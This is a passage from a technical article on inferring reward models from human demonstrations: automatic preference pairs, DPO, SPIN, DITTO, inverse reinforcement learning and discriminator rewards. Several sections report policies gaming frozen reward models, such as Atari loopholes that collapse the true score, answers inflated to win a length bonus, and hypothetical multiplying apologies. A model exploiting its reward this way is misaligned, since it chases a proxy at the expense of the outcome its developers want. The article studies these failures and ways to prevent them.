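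This gap may do little harm at first, because the reward model seldom has to score rude answers from a policy that almost never writes them, and the KL penalty keeps that policy close to its polite starting point. The gap matters more if reinforcement learning moves the policy away from that point, or if another developer uses the same reward model to train a less polite policy. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest, would show annotators some of the new rude answers.

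Reward models seem to be less accurate on answers outside the range they trained on. In the summarisation data that Huang and colleagues used, the training comparisons covered 47 pairings of policies, and the validation comparisons covered 241. They attribute their reward models' lower accuracy on the validation set to this wider range. The data concerns the quality of summaries, so it's only indirect evidence about rudeness.

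Malik and colleagues ran short of bad answers when they built their safety questions. Each question needed three, but most recent language models refused whenever they should. They had to include models with deliberately weak safety training and use special instructions to get bad answers from other models.

A developer could get rude answers in the same way, by telling a model to be curt or insulting. But this rudeness may be easier to detect than rudeness a policy produces without being told to. When Malik and colleagues collected factual errors for the benchmark, reward models were worse at rejecting mistakes that language models had made naturally than those made on instruction.

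## Ranking the human answer above a model's answer

Demonstrations can also go straight into the reward model's training data. For each prompt, the developer labels the annotator's demonstration as the chosen answer and an answer sampled from the policy as the rejected one, without anyone comparing the two, then trains with the Bradley-Terry loss as usual. InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations would have given about 13,000 preference pairs with one sample per prompt, or 130,000 with ten, without any more work from annotators.

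### What a single pair teaches

The effect is easiest to see in a reward model much simpler than a neural network. Suppose the model uses four features of an answer. Courtesy, slurs and explicit content are each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the fourth feature is length in hundreds of words. The score is a weighted sum of these features, r = w · f. The gap between the scores of a demonstration D and a sample S is then w · (f(D) − f(S)). The Bradley-Terry formula converts this gap into P, the predicted probability that D is the better answer.

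The loss is −log P. If the gap grows by a small amount, the loss falls by (1 − P) times that amount, and the gap itself changes with the weights in proportion to f(D) − f(S). One training step with step size 1 therefore changes the weights as follows:

new w = old w + (1 − P) × (f(D) − f(S))

Suppose all the weights start at zero. The demonstration is courteous and 120 words long, and the policy's sample is curt and 80 words long. The features differ by (1, 0, 0, 0.4). Both answers score zero, so P is 0.5 and the weights move by half the difference, to (0.5, 0, 0, 0.2).

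In the next pair, the demonstration has the same features as before, but the sample contains a slur. The difference is (1, −1, 0, 0.4). The current weights give a gap of 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.58, which makes P about 0.64, so the weights move by 0.36 times the difference.

| | Courtesy | Slur | Explicit content | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration in both pairs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Sample in the first pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
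| Weights after the first pair | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sample in the second pair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weights after the second pair | 0.86 | −0.36 | 0 | 0.34 |

The weight on slurs stayed at zero until a rejected answer contained one. Courteous demonstrations alone, however many, would not have changed it. The weight on explicit content is still zero, so explicit content does not affect this reward model's scores. A developer who wants a contrast between the demonstrations and the rejected answers could generate the rejected answers with the language model from before fine-tuning, whose answers are probably ruder.

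The reward model gives weight to length only because the demonstrations happened to be longer than the policy's samples. After two pairs, an extra 250 words raise the score as much as courtesy does, so a curt reply of 400 words scores 1.37 while a courteous one of 120 words scores 1.27. If the annotators had written shorter answers than the policy, the model would have learned to prefer brevity. The label records only who wrote each answer, so the model can learn to reward any feature that distinguishes the annotators' answers from the policy's.

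A neural reward model learns its own features, and training changes these along with the weights. As a result, a word that never appeared in a rejected answer may still get a low score because it resembles one that did.

### Automatic labels in Atari games

The idea predates chatbots. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained programs to play nine video games without access to the score. A reward model replaced the score. It learned from comparisons between clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program that could see the true score compared the clips, which let the researchers run many experiments and check how good the learned reward was.

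An expert game tester recorded a few rounds of each game. The policy first imitated these recordings and then played on its own, and the annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from this early play. In some runs the researchers also paired each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the expert's recordings and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better, which added 1,000 comparisons to the first 500. The two clips could come from different moments in the game, so they were less closely matched than two answers to the same prompt.

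These automatic labels improved play in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a beginner can play for a long time without scoring. They made no significant difference in most of the other games. In Private Eye, adding ordinary comparisons to imitation made the policy much worse unless the automatic labels were also used. Asking for comparisons between two expert clips changed nothing.

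Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new policies against them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse than the original ones. They exploited loopholes that raised the reward model's score while the game score collapsed. The researchers saw lasting failures of this kind only with frozen reward models. In normal training, annotators kept comparing clips of the policy's latest play, so they could mark clips down once it began to exploit a loophole.

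Comparisons built from demonstrations have the same weakness if the developer samples the rejected answers only once. Suppose the demonstrations contain one apology each and the early samples none. The reward model learns that apologies are good, and the policy starts writing five. No rejected answer in the data contains five apologies, so nothing there counts against them. If the developer samples again from the new policy, the demonstration with one apology now beats an answer with five, and the reward model can learn that there is such a thing as too many. (The four-feature model above couldn't learn this even with a feature for the number of apologies, since a single weight can only make more apologies always better or always worse.)

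### Using the policy as its own reward model

A developer can also train on these pairs without building a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the usual method, known as DPO. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which the policy's probability for an answer is π₀ × exp(r/β) / Z. Solving this for the reward gives:

r(prompt, answer) = β × log( π(answer | prompt) / π₀(answer | prompt) ) + β × log Z

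Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. The remaining score can be calculated from the policy and its reference, and an answer scores well if training has made it more likely. DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, this removes both the reward-modelling stage and the reinforcement learning.

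Suppose β is 0.1, and the demonstration and the sample each have 60 tokens. Suppose also that training has made each token of the demonstration about 9% more likely than under π₀, and each token of the sample about 8% less likely. The logarithms for the whole answers are then about 5 and −5, so the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and the predicted probability that the demonstration is better is 73%.

Here too, the loss depends only on the gap. If the logarithms were −5 and −15, the loss would be the same, even though training would have made the courteous demonstration less likely and reduced the sample's probability by a larger factor.

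*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a training method built on such pairs. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) describes SPIN as DPO with the dataset's answer as the winner and the previous policy's answer as the loser. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which presents a software toolkit for this kind of training, sets out the steps of a round. The current policy answers every prompt in the demonstration data. The software pairs each answer with the demonstration for the same prompt and trains a new policy on the pairs, with the old one frozen as π₀. The new policy then replaces the old one and generates the rejected answers for the next round.

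Chen and colleagues describe this as a game in which the new policy tries to tell demonstrations from the old policy's answers, while the old policy tries to write answers that pass for demonstrations. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training stops only when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. They also give a formula for the ideal result of one round:

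new policy ∝ old policy × (demonstrations / old policy)^(1/β)

Each term here is the probability of an answer, and ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose every answer is either courteous or curt, and 90% of the demonstrations are courteous but only 50% of the policy's answers are. With β at 2, the policy's courteous share rises to 75% after one round, 84% after two and 87% after three, approaching 90% but never passing it. A reward model that had learned to score courteous answers higher would keep pushing the share towards 100%, subject to the KL penalty, whereas SPIN also reproduces the annotators' occasional curtness. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes the method as recovering a policy at the level of the demonstrations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the data imposes a ceiling.

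SPIN also gives little to a developer who wants a reward model to use elsewhere. The score in each round compares the new policy with the old one, so once the policy stops changing, every answer scores zero. To get a useful score, the developer has to keep the first policy and compare the final one with it. An answer then scores highly if it became more likely over all of training, which would favour courteous answers in this example.

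In Chen and colleagues' experiment, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The gain was 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second, and less after that. The benchmarks cover common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and arithmetic, so they don't measure whether the model's tone or style improved. Chen and colleagues refer to human responses, but their 50,000 training examples came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so the experiment ranked a stronger model's answers above a weaker model's.

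Other researchers have reported problems with SPIN or smaller gains from it. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) reports that its optimisation is unstable from round to round and that its training objective doesn't match how the policy generates text. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) ran two rounds of SPIN on the same starting model as the original experiment and gained 1.5 points, compared with about 4 in the original, though the two groups may have set up the benchmarks differently. With the same total amount of training, refreshing the samples ten times instead of twice barely changed the average score (61.03 against 61.02).

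Li and colleagues provide evidence that training a model to rank demonstrations above its own samples teaches it something that the demonstrations alone don't. From a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, they kept only the answers people had preferred. On new pairs, a policy trained on these answers by ordinary supervised fine-tuning gave a higher probability to the answers people had rejected. Policies trained to favour the preferred answers over their own samples gave a higher probability to the ones people had chosen.

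One of their methods trains a separate reward model, and its update differs from the one in the table. It moves the weights by the difference between the demonstration's features and the sample's, divided by β, without the factor (1 − P). The steps therefore shrink only when the policy's samples start to resemble the demonstrations, not as the reward model becomes more confident.

### A few emails in one person's style

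The best evidence on style comes from a much smaller set of demonstrations. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, 2024) trained a language model to write like a particular person from fewer than ten examples of that person's writing. Their method, DITTO, first fine-tunes the model briefly on the examples with supervised learning. It then samples many answers to the same prompts and trains the model with DPO, ranking each example above the samples.

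A model can easily memorise so few examples. To counter this, Shaikh and colleagues also kept and ranked samples from earlier stages of training. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compared an example with a current sample, 20% compared an example with an older sample, and 10% compared a newer sample with an older one. This last kind assumes that the policy keeps improving, which the researchers generally observed but say they can't guarantee. Unlike SPIN, DITTO keeps the same reference policy throughout.

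On emails, blog posts and news articles by known authors, DITTO's win rate was on average 11 percentage points higher than supervised fine-tuning's and 33 points higher than when the examples were put in the prompt. SPIN, a method designed for thousands of demonstrations, scored 20 points below DITTO. In another study, 16 people each edited emails written by GPT-4 until they were satisfied, and the edited emails became the examples. DITTO beat supervised fine-tuning by 12 points and prompts the participants wrote themselves by 28. Shaikh and colleagues also found that learning one person's preferences took about a tenth as much data with demonstrations as with comparisons.

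These results suggest that ranking a person's text above a model's can convey fairly fine points of style. But the labels reward something close to imitation of that person, so if they sign every email "Cheers", a policy that learns to do the same has succeeded. A reward model for a billing desk should learn the courtesy in its demonstrations and ignore one annotator's favourite sign-off. Taking hundreds of samples for each of seven emails doesn't help it tell the two apart, since the same seven emails win every time.

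### Editing the model's answer

In a more controlled design, an annotator edits the policy's answer instead of writing a new one. Suppose the policy's 80-word reply to a billing complaint is correct but opens with "As our terms make clear". The annotator replaces those words with an apology and leaves the rest alone, making the reply 82 words long. The edited reply is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one. In the four-feature model, the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's are (1, 0, 0, 0.02), so the first step gives courtesy a weight of 0.5, as before, but length a weight of only 0.01.

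Editing suits DPO particularly well. A language model's probability for a token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it, so the text before the first edited word has the same probability in both answers and cancels out when DPO compares them. Supervised fine-tuning on the edited reply would instead train mostly on words that the policy wrote itself.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, includes human edits of 14,461 model answers. Various language models first answered prompts from real chatbot users. Three to five annotators then wrote a few sentences of feedback on each answer, and a separate group edited the answer to follow the feedback. The researchers left out answers that most annotators had called perfect, which needed no editing, and answers that most had called unhelpful, which needed rewriting from scratch. More than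 7,000 annotators took part in the project.

Editing lengthened answers to general prompts by only 34 characters on average, or 2%, though individual edits varied widely. Answers about code grew by 782 characters, perhaps because editors added comments and handled more cases.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on edits of 3,274 answers. The chosen answer was always an edit that followed the feedback. In half of the pairs, the rejected answer was an edit in which the annotator ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. In the other half, it was the unedited original. The researchers included the originals because a model they had fine-tuned on the edits returned its input unchanged about 30% of the time. They suspect that copying was an easy way to lower the loss, since human editors had kept most of the opening words. After reinforcement learning with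 the reward model, the copying stopped, and the score on a benchmark of hard prompts rose slightly, from 86.4 to 87.0.

When both answers in a pair are human edits, the reward model can't do well just by recognising human writing. It could still rely partly on length. The good edits were about 155 characters longer than the bad ones on average, because annotators who ignored the feedback tended to delete text, which is easier than writing it.

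HelpSteer3 shows that the design can work but offers little on tone. Its feedback concerned helpfulness, and the researchers filtered out prompts and answers with profanity or other unsafe content. A developer who wanted a reward model to score courtesy would have to ask editors to change an answer's tone but keep its content. Editing also can't provide a contrast with text the policy never writes, such as a slur.

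Pairs can also come from one writer working in several styles. In the ChatGPT-written answers for academia, business, entertainment and literature that Cheng and colleagues used, the average length ranged only from 137 to 145 words, while the score for ease of reading ranged from 51 for academia to 65 for entertainment. A reward model trained on those pairs is unlikely to learn a preference about length, and it can't learn to prefer one author over another because ChatGPT wrote both answers. A human annotator could create a similar pair by writing a warm and a formal reply to the same complaint.

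### When the human answer is worse

Labeling pairs automatically means assuming that the demonstration is better than the model's sample. Shaikh and colleagues state this assumption explicitly: the demonstrator's writing earns the highest average reward. This is nearly true by definition for a person's own emails, but only on average, not for every pair. When a contractor answers a stranger's complaint, whether the assumption holds depends on the contractor and on how good the policy already is.

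The assumption failed in the Atari game Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Good players dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball bounces around behind it, but the expert never did this and averaged only 38 points. With automatic labels the policy reached about 85, but Ibarz and colleagues found that it would have done better without them. In Enduro, a racing game in which the policy easily outplayed the expert, demonstrations hurt performance even without automatic labels, because the policy was also learning to imitate them. Phasing out the imitation helped in Enduro but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge, where the policy still needed the expert.

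A policy can also become more courteous than its demonstrators. Suppose a hurried annotator answers a complaint in 20 curt words, while the policy writes a courteous reply of 80. The difference between demonstration and sample is (−1, 0, 0, −0.6), and the first training step gives courtesy a weight of −0.5. The reward model has started to penalize courtesy, even though readers would prefer the courteous reply.

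Over a whole dataset, whether the reward model learns to reward or penalise courtesy depends on which side is more often the more courteous one. Suppose the demonstration is more courteous in 20% of pairs, the sample in 30%, and the two are equal in the rest. The equal pairs don't affect the result. In the others, the more courteous answer is labelled as better only 40% of the time, so if nothing else distinguishes the answers, the loss is lowest when courtesy changes the reward by log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. This would be true even if half of the demonstrations were perfectly polite. The risk of penalising courtesy has probably become more serious since 2022, as the models that write the samples have improved.

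Ibarz and colleagues limited the damage from wrong labels by assuming that annotators choose at random 10% of the time. Their loss replaces P with 0.9 × P + 0.05, which never falls below 5%, so a single wrong label adds at most −log 0.05, or about 3, to the loss. The ordinary loss has no upper limit. This method works for scattered mistakes, but it would not protect a reward model from annotators who are consistently curter than the policy.

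The assumption is fairly easy to check. A developer can show annotators a few hundred of the automatic pairs, without revealing which answer a person wrote, and ask which has the better tone. If they pick the demonstration 80% of the time, the developer can train the reward model to predict an 80% chance that the demonstration is preferred, instead of 100%. If they pick it less than half the time, the developer should not use the automatic labels to teach tone.

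## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Automatic labels treat every demonstration as better than the sample paired with it. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes only that demonstrators write high-reward answers more often than low-reward ones. It searches for a reward function under which a well-trained policy would write as they do. A few curt replies among the demonstrations fit this assumption, since good writers occasionally produce them.

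Many reward functions fit any set of demonstrations, so the search for one needs a constraint. For example, if every answer earned the same reward, every way of writing would be optimal, including the demonstrators'. The KL penalty provides this constraint. With reference policy π₀ and penalty strength β, a reward function r has only one best policy, which gives an answer the probability π₀ × exp(r/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. DPO starts from the same formula.

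Each reward function therefore predicts how often each answer appears, and a developer can check that prediction against the demonstrations. For example, a constant reward predicts that people write exactly like the reference policy, and this prediction is usually wrong.

### Making the demonstrations likely

Li and colleagues look for the reward function whose best policy gives the demonstrations the highest probability. The logarithm of that probability has three parts:

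log π(demonstration) = r(demonstration) / β + log π₀(demonstration) − log Z

Training can't change the middle part, but it can raise the first by scoring the demonstration higher. The catch is that Z adds up π₀ × exp(r/β) over all possible answers. It grows when any answer's score goes up, and it grows most for answers the policy often writes. The gradient weighs these two effects against each other:

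gradient = (1/β) × (average gradient of r on demonstrations − average gradient of r on the policy's own answers)

Each step raises the scores of demonstrations and lowers those of the policy's samples. When the score r is a weighted sum of features, its gradient with respect to the weights is the feature vector. The update has no (1 − P) factor, unlike the Bradley-Terry update, because this method doesn't convert score gaps into probabilities.

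Suppose courtesy is the only feature, with weight w, and β is 1. Courteous openings appear in 90% of the demonstrations and 40% of the reference policy's answers. At w = 0 the gradient is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the weight rises. At w = 1 the best policy is courteous 64% of the time and the gradient falls to 0.26. The gradient reaches zero at w = 2.60, where the policy is courteous in 90% of its answers, as the demonstrations are.

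The weight of 2.60 measures how much courtesy the reference policy lacked, not how much people value it. If the reference policy had already been courteous 90% of the time, the weight would have stayed at zero. A developer who infers a reward using a courteous reference policy may therefore get a reward model that gives courtesy no weight. Curt annotators remain a problem, because the weight turns negative if the demonstrations are less courteous than the reference policy's answers.

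The inferred weight also depends on the β used to infer it. If the developer later halves β and trains against the same reward, the policy will be courteous 99% of the time instead of 90%.

### What this adds to supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning also makes the demonstrations likely, but learning a reward first can keep the policy from putting all its probability on them. Li and colleagues give an example with three possible answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, and a single demonstration of the third. Fine-tuning pushes the third answer's probability to 100%. If the reward can only range from 0 to R, inverse reinforcement learning raises it only to exp(R/β) / (2 + exp(R/β)). With R equal to 2β, the third answer gets 79% and the other two keep about 11% each. A policy trained on one formal apology could still write a warm one. Without the cap on the reward,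 inverse reinforcement learning would also push the probability to 100%.

Another argument for inferring a reward is that supervised fine-tuning only trains the policy to predict the next word of replies that annotators wrote, so it never practises continuing a reply it has begun badly itself. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical results in which the worst-case error of pure imitation grows with the square of the reply's length. A reward can score the policy's own complete answers, including those with a bad opening such as "As our terms make clear".

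Li and colleagues tested the method with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a separate 1-billion-parameter reward model. They trained the reward model once on 10,000 demonstrations and then trained the policy against it, without alternating between the two. The resulting policy scored higher than one fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. However, a published reward model had selected those 10,000 answers as the best of a larger set, and the same model then graded the policies. The test therefore measures how well each method learned the published model's preferences. Their proof shows that training converges, but they say it is unclear what the policy converges to.

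Zeng and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, do alternate between policy and reward model updates. In each round, they train the policy against the current reward model, pair its new answers with the demonstrations, and update the reward model on those pairs. They use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for the update, so in practice they are again labelling pairs automatically, with fresh samples every round.

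In one experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model wrote 10,000 summaries of Reddit posts as demonstrations for a 1-billion-parameter model. After supervised fine-tuning, the small model's summaries beat the large model's 24% of the time, as judged by a GPT-4 model. Inverse reinforcement learning raised this to 33%.

The second experiment used UltraChat's model-written dialogues and tested the reward model on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, which measures how often a model picks the better of two answers. After two rounds, average accuracy had risen from 55.9% to 69.8%. Accuracy using the score implied by SPIN's policy had fallen to 38.9% by the same point, which supports keeping a separate reward model if the developer wants to use it elsewhere. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 37.3% to 79.6%, but accuracy on safety questions, where slurs and explicit content come up, fell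 from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the same as guessing. Perhaps few of the dialogues called for a refusal, so the reward model had little chance to learn when to prefer one.

### A classifier as the reward

Another way to infer a reward is to train a classifier, known as a discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the policy's own answers. Its output D is the probability that an answer is a demonstration. If it sees equal numbers of both and classifies as well as anyone could, its log-odds have a simple form:

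log( D / (1 − D) ) = log( share of this answer among demonstrations / share among the policy's answers )

In the courtesy example, courteous openings make up 90% of demonstrations and 40% of samples, so a courteous answer scores ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 and a curt one scores ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. The difference is 2.60, the same weight that maximum likelihood gave with β = 1.

Training the policy on this reward makes it more courteous, and the developer can then train the discriminator again on the policy's new answers. The scores change as follows:

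| Share of the policy's answers that are courteous | Score of a courteous answer | Score of a curt answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.81 | −1.79 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | −0.10 | 2.30 |

When 90% of the policy's answers are courteous, the discriminator can no longer use courtesy to distinguish them from the demonstrations, and the reward for courtesy falls to zero. If the policy overshoots to 99%, curt answers receive a higher reward than courteous ones until the rate comes back down. A refitted reward therefore trains the policy to match the demonstrations' rate of courtesy. A frozen reward from the first row always scores a courteous answer 2.60 higher, however courteous the policy becomes, and only the KL penalty limits the increase. The frozen reward models in the Atari experiments encouraged the same kind of excess.

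This makes it hard for a developer to get a reusable reward model. Refitting the discriminator keeps the policy from becoming excessively courteous, but if the run succeeds, the final discriminator no longer rewards courtesy. The discriminator from the start of the run does reward it, but another policy trained on a frozen copy may take courtesy too far.

### Eight features and two audiences

A discriminator that reads raw text can use any difference between demonstrations and samples. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts its discriminator to eight numbers per answer. Two are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, from 1 to 10, by Google's Gemma 3 27B. Five describe the answer's mix of topics, estimated from its vocabulary, and the last is its length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and the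 product of every pair, which makes 44 terms.

The PARED method uses log D as the reward instead of the log-odds. In the courtesy example, the reward would be −0.37 for a courteous answer and −1.95 for a curt one, then −0.69 for both once the rates match.

The reward has so few terms that a developer can see what it favours. But PARED can't learn anything the features leave out. None of the eight features measures courtesy, so courtesy could only affect the reward through the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, the vocabulary or the length. A developer who wanted to teach tone would need to add a rating for it.

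GPT-5.1, not humans, wrote the demonstrations, despite the paper's title. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once under instructions for adult users and once under stricter, age-appropriate instructions for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, so the same feature could count differently for adults and children. A single policy, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, served both audiences, and a label in the prompt identified which one it was addressing.

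Wiliński and colleagues first tested the discriminators without training a policy. The discriminators scored the demonstration above an answer from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. They were then used to pick the best of 16 answers that GPT-OSS-20B wrote to the same prompt. Their picks beat a random alternative only 54% of the time for adults, which is too close to chance to show a benefit, and 63% for children. The researchers suspect that the 16 answers were too alike. Whatever the reason, a score that reliably distinguishes between two sources may be much less useful for choosing between answers from one source, which a reward model has to do in training.

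Training the policy worked better. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained policy's answers with the original Qwen's on 400 new prompts per audience. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers left out pairs on which it changed its mind. The table gives the share of the remaining comparisons that each policy won, using 4,000 demonstrations:

| Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
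| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising the two ratings | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

DPO used the demonstrations as chosen answers and saved answers from the policy as rejected ones. PARED came out ahead when it followed fine-tuning, though its margin of error overlaps with DPO's and the researchers did not compare the two directly. On its own, PARED did worse than fine-tuning. But with only 500 demonstrations, the win rate was 57.9% for fine-tuning, 64.6% for PARED alone, and 65.5% for the two together, so the reward seems to help most when there are few answers to imitate.

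The row for maximising the two ratings tests the central idea. This method uses the same helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as PARED but pushes them as high as possible, whatever their levels in the demonstrations. For Qwen, this undid part of the benefit of fine-tuning, which favours matching the demonstrations' levels over maximising the ratings. For another policy, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, maximising did better. It won 75.9% of comparisons when applied after fine-tuning, while PARED won 61.8% and improved only the answers for children. The better approach evidently depends on the model, and two models are too few to explain why.

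### The frozen reward that liked long answers

Wiliński and colleagues normally refit the discriminators with every batch of new answers, weighting recent answers and the original data equally. To test whether refitting mattered, they also trained a fine-tuned Qwen with the discriminators frozen. Length had a positive weight in both discriminators (2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children), and its square added a further bonus.

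The policy learned to exploit the bonus, and its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the frozen discriminators ranked the policy's answers above real demonstrations about 92% of the time. An answer can't resemble the demonstrations more than the demonstrations themselves do, so with any discriminator reward, a result like this is a useful warning that the policy is exploiting the reward.

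With refitting, the average answer length went from 553 to 648 tokens, and the discriminators could barely distinguish the policy's answers from the demonstrations. The refitted policy won 85.8% of comparisons with the original Qwen, while the frozen one won 58.1%. When the judge compared the two policies directly, the refitted one won 84.2% of the time.

Removing length from the features worked nearly as well. The frozen reward then won 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%. A developer who spots an exploitable feature in time can therefore delete it, but refitting also helps against features nobody has spotted. For example, if the features included the number of apologies, a frozen reward might make apologies multiply in the same way. With a frozen reward, answers did not grow uncontrollably longer when training started from the original Qwen instead of the fine-tuned one.

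One result fits the theory badly. When PARED started from the original Qwen, the distance between its features and the demonstrations' fell by about 69%, as the theory predicts. When it started from the fine-tuned Qwen, the distance roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, yet this run had the best win rate. Something other than closer matching must have led the judge to prefer its answers. The researchers concede that part of the gain may come from the judge's preference for a certain style or length. In one example, a child's conversation turns to using an animal as a weapon. The fine-tuned policy declines and suggests talking to a trusted adult, while the PARED policy adds a list of things to do instead. A parent might find the list kind or long-winded, but no people judged the answers.

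### Combining human demonstrations with a check

In all of these experiments, language models wrote most or all of the demonstrations that researchers used to infer a reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use human writing for two of their three tasks, fixing bugs in programs and writing stories. Their method, VARL, multiplies two signals:

reward = (1 if the answer passes a check, otherwise 0) × D

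For the double-charged customer, the check might be whether the reply states the correct refund. If the discriminator gives a courteous reply 0.69 and a curt one 0.14, as in the courtesy example, those are their rewards when the refund is correct. When the refund is wrong, the reward is 0 for both. If the two signals were added instead, a courteous reply with the wrong refund would still get 0.69.

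The bug-fixing task shows what each signal contributes. The demonstrations were repairs by human programmers, who usually change little. A policy trained only to pass the tests solved many problems but rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to. A policy trained only on the discriminator made small, human-looking edits but solved no more problems than before. VARL raised the success rate from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as the human ones. Damani and colleagues conclude that editing style is easier to learn from demonstrations than correctness, because the style is visible in every example. Courtesy is visible in the same way, so a discriminator could plausibly learn it too.

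For stories, the demonstrations were 25,000 highly rated responses to writing prompts on Reddit. No program can verify that a story is good, so the check was a language model's judgment of whether the policy's story was better than the human one. Training on that judgment alone gave the policy a narrow style. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL kept the mix of tones closer to the human mix. GPT-5.5 judged VARL's stories better than human ones 22% of the time, up from 2% before training and slightly below the rate for the policy trained on the judgment alone.

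This is the most direct evidence so far that human demonstrations can shape tone through a learned reward. The demonstrations shaped the distribution of tones across stories. Some human stories are ominous, so VARL's could be too, in roughly the same proportion. That variety is less useful to a billing desk that wants every reply to be courteous.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could preserve the human style without a discriminator. A stronger penalty helped only a little with the stories and reduced the gain in win rate. They attribute this to the penalty working token by token, while tone is a property of the whole text. A story can turn gloomy even when each of its words is quite likely.

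Their discriminator received only a language model's summary of each story's plot, style and tone. When the researchers gave it the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter as the policy and discriminator adapted to each other. So refitting, which fixed the length problem in PARED, did not by itself prevent one here. What the discriminator is given seems to matter at least as much as refitting it.

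### Aiming for the demonstration's score

Demonstrations can also limit excess without teaching the reward model anything. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start with an existing reward model and change the goal. The policy no longer tries to score as high as possible. It tries to score the same as the human answer to the same prompt:

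new reward = −( r(prompt, policy's answer) − r(prompt, demonstration) )²

A reward model might mistakenly give extra points for every apology. If the demonstration contains one apology and scores 1.2, a similar reply that scores 1.1 receives a reward of −0.01, while a reply with five apologies that scores 3.2 receives −4. The faulty bonus is still in the reward model, but adding apologies to exceed the demonstration's score now lowers the reward. The target score also changes with the prompt, so a sarcastic demonstration for Marv and an apologetic one for the billing desk could each set their own target.

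Rita and colleagues call this Reward Calibration from Demonstration. They tested it on film reviews, with a classifier that rewarded positive sentiment. Maximising that reward without a KL penalty gave near-perfect scores but very unnatural text. With calibration, the scores stayed close to those of real reviews, and the text was about as natural as text from supervised fine-tuning and more reliably positive. A well-chosen KL penalty did about as well, but finding it took many training runs.

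Matching a score is a weak form of imitation, because very different answers can have the same score. On a summarisation task, the demonstrations scored 4.14 on average and were 40 tokens long, while the calibrated policy scored 4.17 with summaries of 138 tokens. The average length fell to 39 tokens only after the researchers added length as a second reward with its own target. Tone would presumably have the same problem. If the reward model ignores courtesy, a curt reply can hit the target exactly, and the developer would need to calibrate a separate courtesy score. The method also needs a demonstration for every training prompt, whereas a reward model can score answers to prompts that no annotator has seen.

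### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

A developer who has both kinds of data can let demonstrations give the reward model a rough idea and use comparisons to correct it. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, worked this out for robots. Their method, DemPref, keeps a probability for every possible set of weights w instead of a single best guess. The demonstrations determine the starting probabilities:

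P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(w) × exp( b × w · (sum of the demonstrations' features) )

P(w) is the probability of the weights w before any data, and b is how much we trust the demonstrators. Each comparison multiplies the probability of w by the chance that someone with those weights would have made the same choice.

This offers a way to separate what the annotator meant in a demonstration from what was habit. Suppose two demonstrations both contain an apology and contractions. Each feature has the value +1 if present and −1 if absent, and its weight is equally likely at first to be +1 or −1. With b at 0.5, the two demonstrations raise the probability that people like apologies to 88%, and the probability that they like contractions to 88% as well. Because the probabilities are the same, we can't tell from these demonstrations whether one feature was deliberate and the other a habit.

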